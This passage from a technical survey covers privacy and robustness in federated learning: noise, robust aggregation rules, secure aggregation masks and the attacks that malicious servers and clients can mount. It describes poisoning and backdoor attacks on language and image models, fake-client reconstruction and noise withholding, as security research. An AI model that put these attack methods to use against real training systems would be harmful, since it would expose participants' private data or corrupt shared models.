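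A trusted server can avoid the masking problem by removing outliers before it adds central noise. But the privacy calculation has to account for the outlier removal. If one client's update affects which other updates the server keeps, it can change the sum by more than $C$, and noise scaled to $C$ alone no longer gives the stated guarantee.

### Noise and robust aggregation

Many robust aggregation rules assume that honest clients send roughly similar gradients. If these gradients vary by much more than the length of the true gradient, an attacker can send a vector that points opposite to the true gradient and still looks ordinary. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) examines how local noise affects this assumption.

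With $k$ malicious clients out of $n$, the standard proofs for these rules require

$$\frac{\sqrt{V + d\sigma^2}}{\|\nabla F\|} \le R(n,k)$$

Here $V$ is the ordinary variance of honest gradients, summed over all the weights, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each weight, and $\nabla F$ is the true gradient. The limit $R$ depends on the rule. Minimum-diameter averaging (MDA), which averages the $n-k$ gradients closest together, has one of the highest limits among known rules, $R = (n-k)/(\sqrt{8}\,k)$.

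The noise term $d\sigma^2$ grows with the number of weights, while clipping caps the length of the true gradient. In the running example, the noise is at least 1,000 times as long as the true gradient. MDA's guarantee would then hold only if at most one client in 2,829 were malicious, which means none among 1,000.

Guerraoui and colleagues studied record-level DP, where larger batches help because each example has less influence on the average. A client that averages $B$ clipped gradients needs noise with standard deviation

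$$\sigma = \frac{2C\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon B}$$

For a fixed share of malicious clients, the batch size must therefore grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$ to satisfy the condition. For ResNet-50, which has 25.6 million weights, they give a minimum batch size of about 5,000, which is roughly $\sqrt{d}$ without the constants. With $\varepsilon$ near 1, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and a tenth of the clients malicious, the full formula for MDA gives a minimum of about 17,000.

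Another experiment used a model with only 69 weights that identifies phishing websites, and 11 clients, five of them malicious. With batches of 50, the model trained well with noise alone, and it also withstood attacks when the server used MDA without noise. Adding noise during the attacks made MDA noticeably less effective against them. With batches of 500, the model could handle noise and attacks at once. Without either, batches of 10 were enough.

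The result does not prove that privacy and robustness are incompatible. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a rule may still work when the condition is not met. The result also covers only the privacy loss of a single step.

### The limits on privacy, robustness and accuracy

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, replaced this condition with a limit that applies to any method. They assumed a curious server, $n$ clients with $m$ records each, and $k$ malicious clients that can send anything. If a method gives every honest client record-level DP against the server, its training loss must exceed the minimum by at least roughly

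$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2 n m^2} \;+\; \frac{k}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 m^2} \;+\; \frac{k}{n}\,G^2$$

This leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Privacy adds the first term even without attackers. Robustness adds the last term even without privacy. That term depends on how much the honest clients' gradients differ, measured by $G$, because attackers can pass for clients with unusual data. Having both privacy and robustness adds the middle term.

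The middle term arises because attackers can hide in the noise. The privacy noise makes each client's contribution uncertain by about $1/(\varepsilon m)$ along any one direction. If a tenth of the clients are malicious, they can place their updates about three times this far from the honest average and increase the overall spread in that direction by only about 40%. This shifts the average by about a third of $1/(\varepsilon m)$, and the square of that shift gives the middle term.

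The number of weights doesn't appear in the middle term, so the conflict is much milder than the 2021 condition suggested. The ratio of the middle term to the first is $k/d$, so with 100 malicious clients and a million weights, the extra loss of accuracy is roughly a ten-thousandth of the loss from privacy alone. The loss from privacy is still a serious obstacle because, as *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (2023) points out, accuracy falls as models grow unless the operator weakens privacy or recruits more clients.

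Allouah and colleagues also designed a training method that reaches the limit, up to a logarithmic factor, for smooth and strongly convex losses. Each client clips its examples' gradients, adds noise to their average and sends a running average of the noisy gradients over several rounds. This smooths out some of the noise before the server applies an aggregation rule called smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA):

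1. Consider every possible group of $n-k$ clients.
2. For each group, find the direction in which its updates vary most, and measure the variance in that direction.
3. Choose the group for which this variance is smallest, and average its updates.

MDA compares total distances, so noise from all the weights adds up. SMEA measures variation one direction at a time, and the noise along any single direction is far smaller. For older rules such as the median, the best available bound multiplies the middle term by $d$.

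SMEA's drawback is the number of groups the server has to check. With 20 clients, two of them malicious, there are 190. With 1,000 clients, 100 of them malicious, there are about $10^{140}$, which is impossible to check. Allouah and colleagues ran only small experiments and left faster versions to future work.

The lower bound as stated applies only to very small $\varepsilon$, at most about 0.002 for 1,000 clients with 1,000 records each. Allouah and colleagues say that a slightly weaker version holds without this restriction. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, they prove that their method makes progress but not that it is the best possible.

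These results are consistent with the theorems of Georgiev and Hopkins and of Hopkins and colleagues, in which privacy and robustness support each other. Those theorems assume a trusted server that sees the data without noise and protects only what it publishes. The conflict appears when clients also need protection from the server, because the server must then find the attackers from noisy updates alone. SMEA also needs individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

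## How secure aggregation hides individual updates

In the running example, local noise makes the average 32 times noisier than central noise does, because each client has to hide its update on its own. With secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the updates, so the clients' combined noise only has to be enough to protect the sum.

Hiding individual updates also makes it harder for a malicious server to poison the model, because a server can use those updates to partly reconstruct the clients' data. *When the Aggregator Cheats* tested how well a server could plant an advertising backdoor in a medical question-answering model using different data. The backdoor worked 95% of the time with data like the clients' own and 32% of the time with public medical data.

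### Masks that cancel

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents a protocol designed for phones that often lose their connection. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One phone adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds up the results.

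Suppose clients A, B and C hold 3, 5 and 4, and all arithmetic is modulo 100, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 100. A and B agree on the mask 62, A and C on 81, and B and C on 27. The first client in each pair adds the mask.

| Client | Value | Masks | Total | Sent to the server (modulo 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | + 62 + 81 | 146 | 46 |
| B | 5 | − 62 + 27 | −30 | 70 |
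| C | 4 | − 81 − 27 | −104 | 96 |

The server computes 46 + 70 + 96 = 212, which is 12 modulo 100, the correct sum of 3, 5 and 4.

The server learns nothing about A's value from the message 46, because every value from 0 to 99 gives 46 with exactly one combined mask, and all combined masks are equally likely. Ordinary addition would hide less. If A added two masks between 0 and 99 to its value and sent 200, the server would know that the value was at least 2. The modulus also has to be larger than the largest possible sum. With a modulus of 10, the server would get a sum of 2 instead of 12.

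A model update needs a mask for every weight. Two clients can agree on a short secret seed and expand it into these masks with the same pseudorandom generator, so they don't have to exchange a million random numbers. To agree on the seed, each client publishes one key and keeps another private. Each can then compute the seed from its own private key and the other's public key. The server passes on the public keys but can't compute the seed from them.

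### Clients that drop out

If C loses its connection before sending anything, the server has only 46 and 70, which add up to 16 modulo 100 instead of 3 + 5 = 8. The extra 8 comes from the masks 81 and 27, which C should have cancelled and which add up to 108, or 8 modulo 100.

To prepare for dropouts, each client splits its private key into secret shares and gives one to every other client. Any $t$ shares are enough to rebuild the key, while fewer than $t$ reveal nothing about it. When C drops out, the others send the server their shares of C's key. The server rebuilds the key, recomputes the masks 81 and 27, and subtracts them.

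This creates a new problem if C's message was only late. A server that has both C's message and C's masks can compute 96 + 81 + 27 = 204, or 4, which is C's value. Each client therefore adds a second mask that it chooses alone, and also splits this mask into shares. If C's second mask is 58, C sends 54 instead of 96. For each client, the server can ask for shares of either the private key or the second mask, and honest clients never reveal both. If the server has already recovered C's key when the 54 arrives, the server gets 54 + 81 + 27 = 162, or 62, and the second mask still hides the 4.

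The full protocol runs as follows:

1. Each client publishes its public keys.
2. Each client encrypts the shares of its private key and second mask, and sends them to the other clients through the server.
3. Each client sends its masked update.
4. The server announces which clients have answered.
5. The remaining clients send shares of the second masks of those who answered and of the private keys of those who dropped out.
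6. The server removes the remaining masks and obtains the sum.

In step 4, a malicious server could collect both kinds of shares by telling some clients that C had answered and others that it had dropped out. The version that protects against malicious servers therefore adds a round in which the clients sign the list and check one another's signatures. It also needs a trusted directory of signing keys, because otherwise the server could invent clients.

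Bonawitz and colleagues proved that an honest-but-curious server learns only the sum of the clients' updates. If the server also sees everything that up to $t-1$ clients see, it learns only the sum of the other clients' updates. The proof relies on standard assumptions about the encryption and the key exchange.

With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit values, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks. Most of the increase comes from the modulus, because the sum of 1,024 such values can take up 26 bits, so every masked value does too. Computation is a bigger obstacle, since each client must generate a full-length mask for every other client. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* presents a later protocol in which each client's overhead grows far more slowly with the number of clients. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) notes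 that several protocols based on secret shares tolerate only a limited number of client dropouts.

### What the exact sum reveals

The security proof covers only how the server obtains the sum, so the sum itself can still reveal private information. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, give the example of a keyboard model with weights that change only when someone types a particular word. From the sum, the server can tell that at least one person in the round typed the word, but not who. That anonymity gives little protection if the word is a rare surname or part of a password.

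Reconstruction attacks can also work on summed updates. If every client computes a single gradient, the weighted sum of those gradients is the gradient of one large batch, and a large batch doesn't protect every example from gradient matching or from attacks that divide a linear layer's weight gradients by its bias gradients.

Secure aggregation doesn't prevent membership inference attacks that use only the published result. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) describes such an attack on a summary of immune-cell data from several institutions. The summary tends to fit the people whose data went into it better than it fits others, so an attacker can measure how well it fits a given person to estimate whether their data was included.

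Tests on masked messages can give a false impression of safety because they don't measure what the sum of the updates reveals. In *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020), an attacker who read individual CIFAR-10 updates was right 60% to 70% of the time when guessing that a picture was in the training set. With masks, this fell to about 50%, the level of chance, as expected when the attacker sees only random-looking numbers.

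### Noise under the masks

With distributed noise, each client adds a small share of noise to its update before masking it. If A, B and C in the toy case add noise of 1, −2 and 0, they send 47, 68 and 96, which add up to 211, or 11 modulo 100. The server recovers 11 instead of 12 and receives each client's value only in masked form.

Each client's share of the noise is too small to protect its update on its own, but the combined shares match the noise a central server would add, if each client draws its share independently. Kairouz and colleagues point out that if all clients generated the same noise from a shared seed, one curious client could work it out and break the privacy guarantee.

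Ordinary Gaussian noise doesn't fit this protocol, because masks work on whole numbers and Gaussian noise is continuous. Clients must round their values before the server adds them up, so the usual privacy proof for Gaussian noise doesn't apply to the sum. Rounding the noisy sum afterwards would be harmless, since nothing computed from a private output can weaken its privacy. Computers also can't represent continuous noise exactly, and the numerical errors can break the privacy guarantee.

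Kairouz and colleagues solve this with noise that takes only whole-number values. Each client does the following:

1. Clip the update to length $C$.
2. Apply a random rotation that all clients share, which spreads large entries across the whole vector.
3. Divide by a step size $\gamma$ and round each entry up or down at random. For example, 42.3 becomes 42 with probability 70% and 43 with probability 30%, so the average stays the same. If rounding makes the vector too long, repeat it.
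4. Add whole-number noise, reduce the result modulo $m$ and mask it.

The server reads the upper half of the range as negative numbers, then undoes the scaling and the rotation.

The choice of $\gamma$ and $m$ is a compromise. Coarse steps lengthen the rounded updates, which then need more noise. Fine steps need a larger modulus, or sums wrap around, as 12 became 2 modulo 10. In the running example, a step of 0.0003 increases the maximum length of an update by about 1%. A 16-bit modulus then covers sums from −9.8 to 9.8. After the rotation, the entries of the summed updates are typically no larger than 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so sums would very rarely wrap around. Without the rotation, if every client changed the same weight by 1, the changes would add up to 1,000. Kairouz and colleagues found in experiments that 16 bits per value were enough to nearly match the accuracy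 of central Gaussian noise.

The noise follows the discrete Gaussian distribution, which gives each integer $x$ a probability proportional to $e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}$. The sum of two numbers drawn from this distribution is not exactly discrete Gaussian, but the difference is usually tiny. If each number has a variance of 3, the sum's probabilities differ from those of a true discrete Gaussian by a factor of less than $1 + 10^{-12}$. The difference matters more when many clients add very small shares of the noise.

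Agarwal, Kairouz and Liu (2021), in *The Skellam Mechanism for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, avoid this problem with Skellam noise, the difference between two independent Poisson-distributed counts. The sum of independent Skellam numbers is also a Skellam number, so if each of $n$ clients adds noise with variance $\mu/n$, the total noise is Skellam with variance exactly $\mu$. Standard software can also generate it easily. Its privacy guarantee is slightly weaker than that of Gaussian noise with the same variance, but the gap shrinks as the variance, measured in steps, grows. In tests on handwritten characters and two sets of text, models trained with Skellam noise were as accurate as those trained with Gaussian noise when the modulus was large enough.

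### Separating clients over many rounds

A server that follows the protocol can still learn about individual clients by comparing sums from different rounds. Suppose clients A, B and C hold the same values throughout, but only two of them take part in each round. If the sum is 8 for A and B, 9 for B and C, and 7 for A and C, the server can work out that A's value is (8 + 7 − 9)/2 = 3.

Real updates change from round to round, so this calculation gives only an estimate of each client's average update. *Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021) used this approach, which works well only if each client's updates vary little and the server observes enough rounds. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, improved on it by estimating only a few numbers per client instead of a whole update. They used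 their own data to find combinations of weights that indicate whether a certain example was in the training set. The value of such a combination for the summed update is the sum of the clients' values, so the server can solve for each client's value over many rounds. Clients can't detect this because the server doesn't change anything.

The same method can identify clients that send poisoned updates to ruin the model's accuracy, so the leak that threatens honest clients' privacy also gives the server some ability to find attackers.

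How much the server learns about individual clients depends on how often they take part and whether the group changes between rounds. In a large phone network, most clients join too rarely for the server to separate their updates. If every client joins every round, the server can't separate them by comparing rounds either, because each sum contains the same clients. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) relies on this full participation. A participant may discover that some company trained on a particular compound, but can't tell which company as long as all of them join every round. The risk is greatest when a moderate number of clients join repeatedly in changing groups.

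Distributed noise limits this attack because every sum contains fresh noise, although the server can average some of it away over many rounds.

### Different models for different clients

A malicious server can get around secure aggregation without breaking the masks. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, note that clients compute their updates from the model the server sends, so the server influences every update. It can send the normal model to one target and give everyone else a model that produces an update of zero. The sum then equals the target's update, however many clients take part, and the server can try to reconstruct the target's data from that update. In the toy case, B and C would report 0, so the sum would be A's 3.

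The target sees nothing unusual, but the other clients could notice that their updates were zero and refuse to continue, which would leave too few clients for the server to remove the masks. Pasquini and colleagues also describe a version that is harder to notice, in which the server isolates as few as two entries of the target's update. These entries show whether a particular picture was in the target's batch. In tests on three sets of pictures, the answer was correct about 99% of the time for batches of up to 128 pictures, and at least 96% in every setting.

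Central noise doesn't stop a malicious server, which can read the sum before adding the noise. Distributed noise still helps, because the other clients add their shares even when their updates are zero. The target's update is then covered by every client's noise, which protects it as well as if the target had added the full amount itself. However, the server knows whose update it is and can target the same client again, which weakens the protection each time. If the noise is weak, the attack exposes the update almost as clearly as it would without secure aggregation.

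A check that all clients hold the same model prevents the attack itself. Pasquini and colleagues propose two ways to do this:

- **Comparing signatures.** Each client signs a short fingerprint of its model and sends it to the others through the server. If the fingerprints differ, the clients stop. This can require an extra round of communication.
- **Linking the masks to the model.** Each pair of clients computes its mask from both the shared seed and the model they received. If the models differ, the masks don't cancel. For example, if A added 62 but B subtracted 19, the server would get 55 instead of 12. This needs no extra round.

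Both methods require clients to know one another's genuine public keys. They also don't suit systems designed to let clients of different speeds train on different versions of the model.

Even when the check works, the server can send the same malicious model to every client, extract information from the exact sum, or compare sums over many rounds. Protection against these attacks still depends on noise, and the server can't see whether a client has added its share of the noise or sent a false update.

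## What malicious clients can do under secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides a malicious client's update just as well as an honest one's. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's system, presents secure aggregation as protection against "honest but curious" attackers who can read the server's memory. It does not prevent a dishonest client from sending an update of any length, helping the server expose another client, leaving out its share of the noise, or poisoning the model so that other clients' updates reveal more.

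### False inputs

In the toy case, clients A, B and C hold 3, 5 and 4, and the server recovers 12. Suppose C enters 54 instead of 4. After masking, C sends 46 instead of 96, and either number would look random to the server. The server computes 46 + 70 + 46 = 162, or 62 modulo 100, and can't tell whose value is wrong.

If the server knows that honest values lie between 0 and 9, it can reject a sum of 62, because three such values add up to at most 27. But C could enter 19, which brings the sum to 27. A limit on the sum lets C use whatever part of it the honest clients leave unused.

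In the running example, honest clients clip their updates to length 1 before masking them, but the server can't check whether a malicious client has done the same. An update of length 50 moves the average by 0.05 instead of 0.001. A shift of 0.05 is 50 times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction, but the update barely changes the length of the sum. If the honest updates add up to a vector of length 50 at right angles to the attacker's, the attacker's update raises the length of the noisy sum from about 1,001.2 to 1,002.5. The length would rise by the same amount without an attack if the honest updates had been slightly more alike and had added up to a vector of length 71.

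A larger attack is easier to notice but still hard to stop. An update of length 1,000 moves the average by 1. After the random rotation, it adds only about 1 to a typical entry of the sum, so it fits within the range of −9.8 to 9.8 that the 16-bit modulus allows. The noisy sum would have a length of about 1,414, and the server could reject it, but only by discarding the whole round, so an attacker who joined every round could stop training. Tampering with the masks also spoils a round, but *zPROBE* (2022) points out that the resulting errors are uncontrollable and easy to detect, so tampering doesn't help an attacker plant a backdoor.

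False inputs remove the protection against poisoning but leave honest clients' privacy intact. The limits on what $k$ attackers can achieve all assume that no client contributes more than $C$, but a malicious client can now change the sum by far more than that. User-level DP therefore no longer holds for every client. A huge false update doesn't weaken an honest client's guarantee, which depends only on the length of its own update and the total noise. Even a server that knows the false update can only subtract it and recover the same noisy sum as before.

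Noise still obscures a malicious update of length 1. Obscuring one of length 1,000 to the same degree would take 1,000 times as much noise, which would completely hide the honest updates.

Clipping the sum is a poor substitute for clipping each update. Suppose the server clips the sum to length 50, the usual length of the honest updates' sum, and an attacker submits an update of length 5,000 at right angles to it. The server shrinks everything by a factor of about 100, which leaves the attacker's part with length 50 and the honest part with length 0.5. The attacker has then moved the model and removed nearly all the honest progress. To keep any one client from changing the sum by more than 1, the server would have to clip it to length 0.5, since a large enough update can reverse the direction of the clipped sum. Honest progress would then be 100 times slower in every round, even with no attacker.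 If the clients have already added distributed noise, clipping shrinks that too, and the attacker's direction stands out even more.

### Collusion and fake clients

If B and C tell the server that they entered 5 and 4, the server subtracts both from 12 and gets A's 3, even though the masks worked as intended.

Bonawitz and colleagues' proof holds even if the server colludes with up to $t-1$ clients, where $t$ is the number of shares needed to rebuild a secret. Suppose $t$ is 667 in a round of 1,000 clients. With 666 colluding clients, the server learns only the sum of the other 334 updates. One more colluding client gives the group enough shares to rebuild every key and every second mask, so the server can read each of the remaining 333 updates separately.

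Later protocols make similar assumptions. *Chu-ko-nu* (2024), a protocol for aggregation over many rounds, assumes that adversaries control a bounded fraction of the clients and that they control the same clients throughout training. A server that can create clients at any time may break both assumptions.

*Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that exploits this weakness. The server picks one real client, the victim, for a round and fills the other places with fake clients it controls. The fake clients send zeros, so the sum is the victim's update plus the victim's own noise. The server can also alter the model so that the update reveals more examples. In other rounds the server behaves normally, and the finished model is still useful.

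The fake clients have to fill a round, but they can be a tiny share of all clients. In a network of a million phones, 999 fake ones make up about 0.1%. The attack works because the server chooses who takes part. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) also criticises this power in an earlier protocol.

Boenisch and colleagues concede that this is a strong adversary, but note that Google researchers once placed 189 fake devices among the real users training the company's phone keyboard, for a research project. That would not fill a round of 1,000, but *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* gives a practical limit of hundreds of users per secure sum, with larger rounds split into groups. In a group of 190, 189 fake devices could make up everyone but the victim. The cost limits the attack to well-funded adversaries or insiders. Boenisch and colleagues cite research finding that two or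 three employees are usually enough to approve a change to a company's code.

Distributed noise gives the victim little protection against this attack. In the running example, the victim's own share of the noise has a standard deviation of 0.032 along any direction, while its update can have length 1. For one round at $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the bound on $\varepsilon$ rises from 5.3 with everyone's noise to about 650 with only the victim's. The fake clients could add noise as instructed without helping the victim, because the server knows what they added and can subtract it. The attack is therefore stronger than sending honest clients a different model, because in that case their noise stays in the sum.

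The victim's share of the noise still hinders a crude reconstruction. An attacker who searches for a 32 × 32 colour picture pixel by pixel faces relevant noise of length 1.75, almost twice the maximum length of the update. With full local noise, the length would be 55. If the attacker has a picture generator with 100 settings, the relevant noise is only 0.32 long, and the server can target the same victim again to average some of it away. In experiments, Boenisch and colleagues reconstructed pictures and text with high fidelity despite distributed noise.

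They also found that the same noise protected some examples much less than others. Clipping limits the length of the whole update, but an attacker can read an example from the gradients of a single neuron. If that neuron has large gradients and the others have small ones, the update may be short enough not to be clipped while the example still stands out from the noise.

Shi and colleagues conclude from attacks like this one that secure aggregation, with or without distributed noise, is not enough against malicious participants. Boenisch and colleagues advise people to take part only if they trust the server or can add full local noise themselves.

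### Withheld noise

A client can also follow the masking protocol correctly and simply leave out its noise. If a fraction $f$ of the clients do this, the variance of the total noise falls to $1-f$ of its target, and the standard deviation to

$$\sqrt{1-f}\; zC$$

At $f = 20\%$ this is 0.894 in the running example, about 11% below the target of 1. Clients that add their noise but reveal it to the server have the same effect on privacy.

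The usual correction is to assume that a fraction $f$ of clients will add no noise and to have every client add more, with variance $z^2C^2/((1-f)n)$. The table shows how much the missing noise weakens the privacy guarantee in one round at $\delta = 10^{-5}$, and how much extra noise the correction adds if every client is honest.

| Clients that add no noise | Total noise without correction | Bound on $\varepsilon$ without correction | Standard deviation of each corrected share, relative to the original | Total variance if everyone adds the corrected share |
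|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 5.6 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 0.89 | 6.0 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 7.8 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 20 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 0.03 | 650 | 32 | 1,000 |

Allowing for 20% of clients not complying requires fairly little extra noise. If everyone complies, the standard deviation of the total noise is 12% higher than necessary, which the server can offset by recruiting 12% more clients per round. With the same number of clients and a strongly convex loss, the bound on the gap between the expected loss and its minimum rises by 25%, because it is proportional to the noise variance.

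The correction fails if the guess for $f$ is too low. In the last row, every client except one victim is fake, and the corrected share is as large as full local noise. A client that wants protection in that case therefore loses the whole advantage of distributed noise.

An honest server could detect that noise was missing but not identify who had left it out. With 20% of the shares missing, the noisy sum would have a length of about 896 instead of 1,001, and chance changes this length by only about 1. Clients could check this too by measuring how far the shared model moved. But clients colluding with the server can pass the test by adding a random-looking vector of length 447, which gives the sum the right length, and telling the server what the vector is so that it can subtract it.

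Missing noise also makes poisoning slightly easier, because an attacker's update is larger relative to the noise that remains. This effect is minor compared with that of unbounded updates.

### Excess noise

A malicious client can do the opposite and add far too much noise, which strengthens everyone's privacy but ruins the model's accuracy. In the running example, a single client that adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every weight raises the standard deviation of the total noise from 1 to about 3.2. The server would need roughly three times as many clients to bring the noise in the average back to its previous level, and the attacker could respond by adding more.

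Jiang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning*, tested this kind of sabotage on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Their server could see individual updates, but honest clients also added local noise, which made the attackers' noise harder to detect. The compromised clients used a smaller $\varepsilon$ than the honest ones and so added more noise. The attacks slowed training even when the server used Krum or a trimmed mean, which discards extreme values. To get past Krum, the attackers all sent the same update, which made the distances between their updates zero.

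In a subtler version, the attackers add noise of ordinary size but agree to make all of it positive. Honest noise is positive about as often as negative, so much of it cancels in the sum, while the attackers' noise doesn't. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 clients do this with Gaussian shares of the prescribed size. Each adds about 0.025 to every weight on average, so together they shift the sum by about 0.5 per weight. Measured across all weights, this moves the average a distance of 0.5, ten times as far as honest updates with a combined length of 50 do.

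Jiang and colleagues reduced the damage by having clients report the model's loss on their data and excluding updates that raised it. Under secure aggregation, the server could still collect these reports but couldn't test or exclude individual updates. Malicious clients could also report false losses.

### Poisoning to extract data

Even with masking, a client can work out the combined update by comparing the shared model before and after a round. Malicious clients can also influence the model, and therefore what the next updates reveal.

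*Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) describes an early attack of this kind. The attacker wants to know what a class of pictures held by another participant looks like. It trains a picture generator, using the shared model to judge whether the generated pictures belong to that class. It then adds those pictures to its own training data under a false label. The victim's model has to learn finer details to tell the real class from the false one, and those details reach the attacker through the shared model.

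The attack produces typical members of a class rather than copies of training examples. For the horses in CIFAR-10, the results showed that the class contained animals and not cars, which reveals little private information. But if the class contains only photographs of one person, a typical member looks like that person. Hitaj and colleagues argue that secure aggregation doesn't prevent the attack, because it requires only a shared model that has learned the class well.

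Record-level noise doesn't help much either, because it hides whether any single photograph was in the training data, while the attacker wants to learn what all the photographs have in common. User-level DP with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ limits the combined effect of one person's photographs to a factor of 1.65, if they are all on one client. The model then can't learn the face in any detail, so the generator can't either. Hitaj and colleagues mention user-level and device-level DP as alternatives. Neither would hide a class that many clients hold, because the model can learn it without any one client's data.

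Later attacks tried to recover actual training examples. In *Client-side Gradient Inversion Against Federated Learning from Poisoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), malicious clients push the shared model towards being very bad at a chosen class and good at everything else. An honest client with a picture of that class then computes a very large gradient for it, while the gradients for all other pictures are small. The large gradient dominates the combined update, and the attacker applies ordinary gradient matching to the difference between two models.

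In Wei and colleagues' tests, about a fifth of the clients were malicious. In one test on CIFAR-100, with 50 clients and 32 pictures each, the poisoned model's average loss was 229 on the chosen class and 0.15 on the rest. The attack recovered recognisable content from the combined update, while older methods returned only noise. It also worked when the server used robust aggregation. Some of the recovered pictures were noisy, and Wei and colleagues report only that the PSNR stayed above 10. In most tests only one picture in the whole round belonged to the chosen class, and the results got worse with larger batches. Clients could notice the attack, because the model got every picture of the chosen class wrong. Wei and colleagues suggest that clients watch for examples whose loss suddenly rises and leave them out of training.

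Wei and colleagues are right that secure aggregation doesn't stop the attack, since the attack uses only the combined update. They also argue that differential privacy may fail, because the poisoned model makes the target's gradient much larger, so hiding it takes more noise. That is true if the noise is based on how long gradients usually are, but not if honest clients clip their gradients to a maximum length $C$. A gradient of length 10,000 is then cut to length $C$, and the privacy guarantee holds at any weights, even those chosen by an attacker. In the running example, the attacker would be looking for an update of length 1 under noise of length 1,000. If the attackers made up a fifth of the clients and withheld their shares of the noise, it would still be about 894 long.

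Because this attack targets a single picture, record-level DP would be enough if clients clipped each example's gradient and added the right amount of noise.

An attacker doesn't need to see the updates. In *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022), the attacker adds a few false examples to the training data once, then only queries the finished model. The experiments used ordinary central training, but a malicious client could add such examples without breaking the rules of secure aggregation.

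The false examples make the model's behaviour depend heavily on whether a particular target was in the training set. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that labels a picture by a majority vote of its nearest neighbours in the training data. If the classifier uses five neighbours, the attacker adds four copies of the target, two with the right label and two with a wrong one, and a near-copy with the wrong label. The vote is then three to two for the right label if the real target is in the data, and three to two for the wrong label if it isn't. Mislabelled copies also make the genuine example unusually influential in neural networks, although these have no such exact tie.

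| Attack | Measure | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of one CIFAR-10 picture | Members found, with 0.1% false alarms | 7% | 59% |
| Gender in census records | Positives found, with 0.1% false alarms | 1% | 30% |
| Six-digit secret in a language model | Median number of guesses | 9,018 | 230 |
| Membership, attacker supplies half the data | Members found, with 0.1% false alarms | 9% | 16% |

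The first attack needed eight false examples, or 0.02% of the training set. The 230-guess figure is for a strong attacker, who chose the text before the secret and added 64 false sentences.

Differential privacy limits these attacks because its definition covers every possible dataset, including a poisoned one, as Tramèr and colleagues point out. If a membership attack has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it can find at most $e^{\varepsilon} \times 0.1\% + \delta$ of the members. At $\varepsilon = 3$ that is about 2%. Finding 59% would require an $\varepsilon$ of at least 6.4. Weak noise gives no comparable guarantee. If an operator sets the noise level by testing attacks on ordinary examples, a few poisoned examples can make an ordinary example far more exposed than the tests suggested.

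### Finding malicious clients from sums

A server can still learn something about which clients are misbehaving if it sees several different sums. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) borrows this idea from group testing, which finds infected people by testing mixed samples. The server puts clients into overlapping groups, runs secure aggregation within each group and tests each group's model for signs of poisoning.

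For example, suppose clients 1, 2 and 4 form one group and clients 2, 3 and 5 form another. If only the first group fails the test, the attacker is client 1 or client 4. If both fail, client 2 is the simplest explanation, though there could also be one attacker in each group. Testing more groups narrows down the suspects. The server then removes them and trains on the remaining clients' updates.

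Each extra sum reduces privacy somewhat. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that the method gives a client the same protection as secure aggregation among $r$ clients, where $r$ is the smallest number of clients whose combined update the server can isolate by adding and subtracting the group sums. In the example, $r$ is 3. With the groups A and B, B and C, and A and C, it would be 1, because the server could calculate every client's value from those three sums.

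Sums over smaller groups also contain less noise. In the running example, the noise in the sum over a group of 100 clients has a standard deviation of 0.32, so the bound on $\varepsilon$ for that sum alone is about 20. Restoring the full amount of noise in each group would roughly triple the noise in the overall average and make the tests less reliable.

The method also needs some groups without attackers, since it flags everyone if every group fails. A random group of 100 clients has a 37% chance of containing no attackers if 1% of clients are malicious, but only a 0.003% chance if 10% are. Xhemrishi and colleagues therefore designed FedGT for a few dozen organisations rather than phones. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 15 clients, where the malicious clients swapped labels, it identified them with few errors and did much better than a private version of the geometric median, a robust average.

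Few alternatives have appeared since. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) lists only one other method for the same problem, PEAR, which compares updates while they are encrypted.

Kerkouche and colleagues don't need special groups, because their method of separating clients over many rounds can also identify attackers. The server simulates honest and poisoned updates on its own data to learn which combination of weights distinguishes them.

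The test used 50 clients, five of them malicious, with ten participating in each round. The attackers either reversed their updates or trained to increase the loss. On images of digits and clothing, detection reached an F1 score of about 80% within 80 to 100 rounds. Reversed updates were harder to detect because they have the same length as honest ones.

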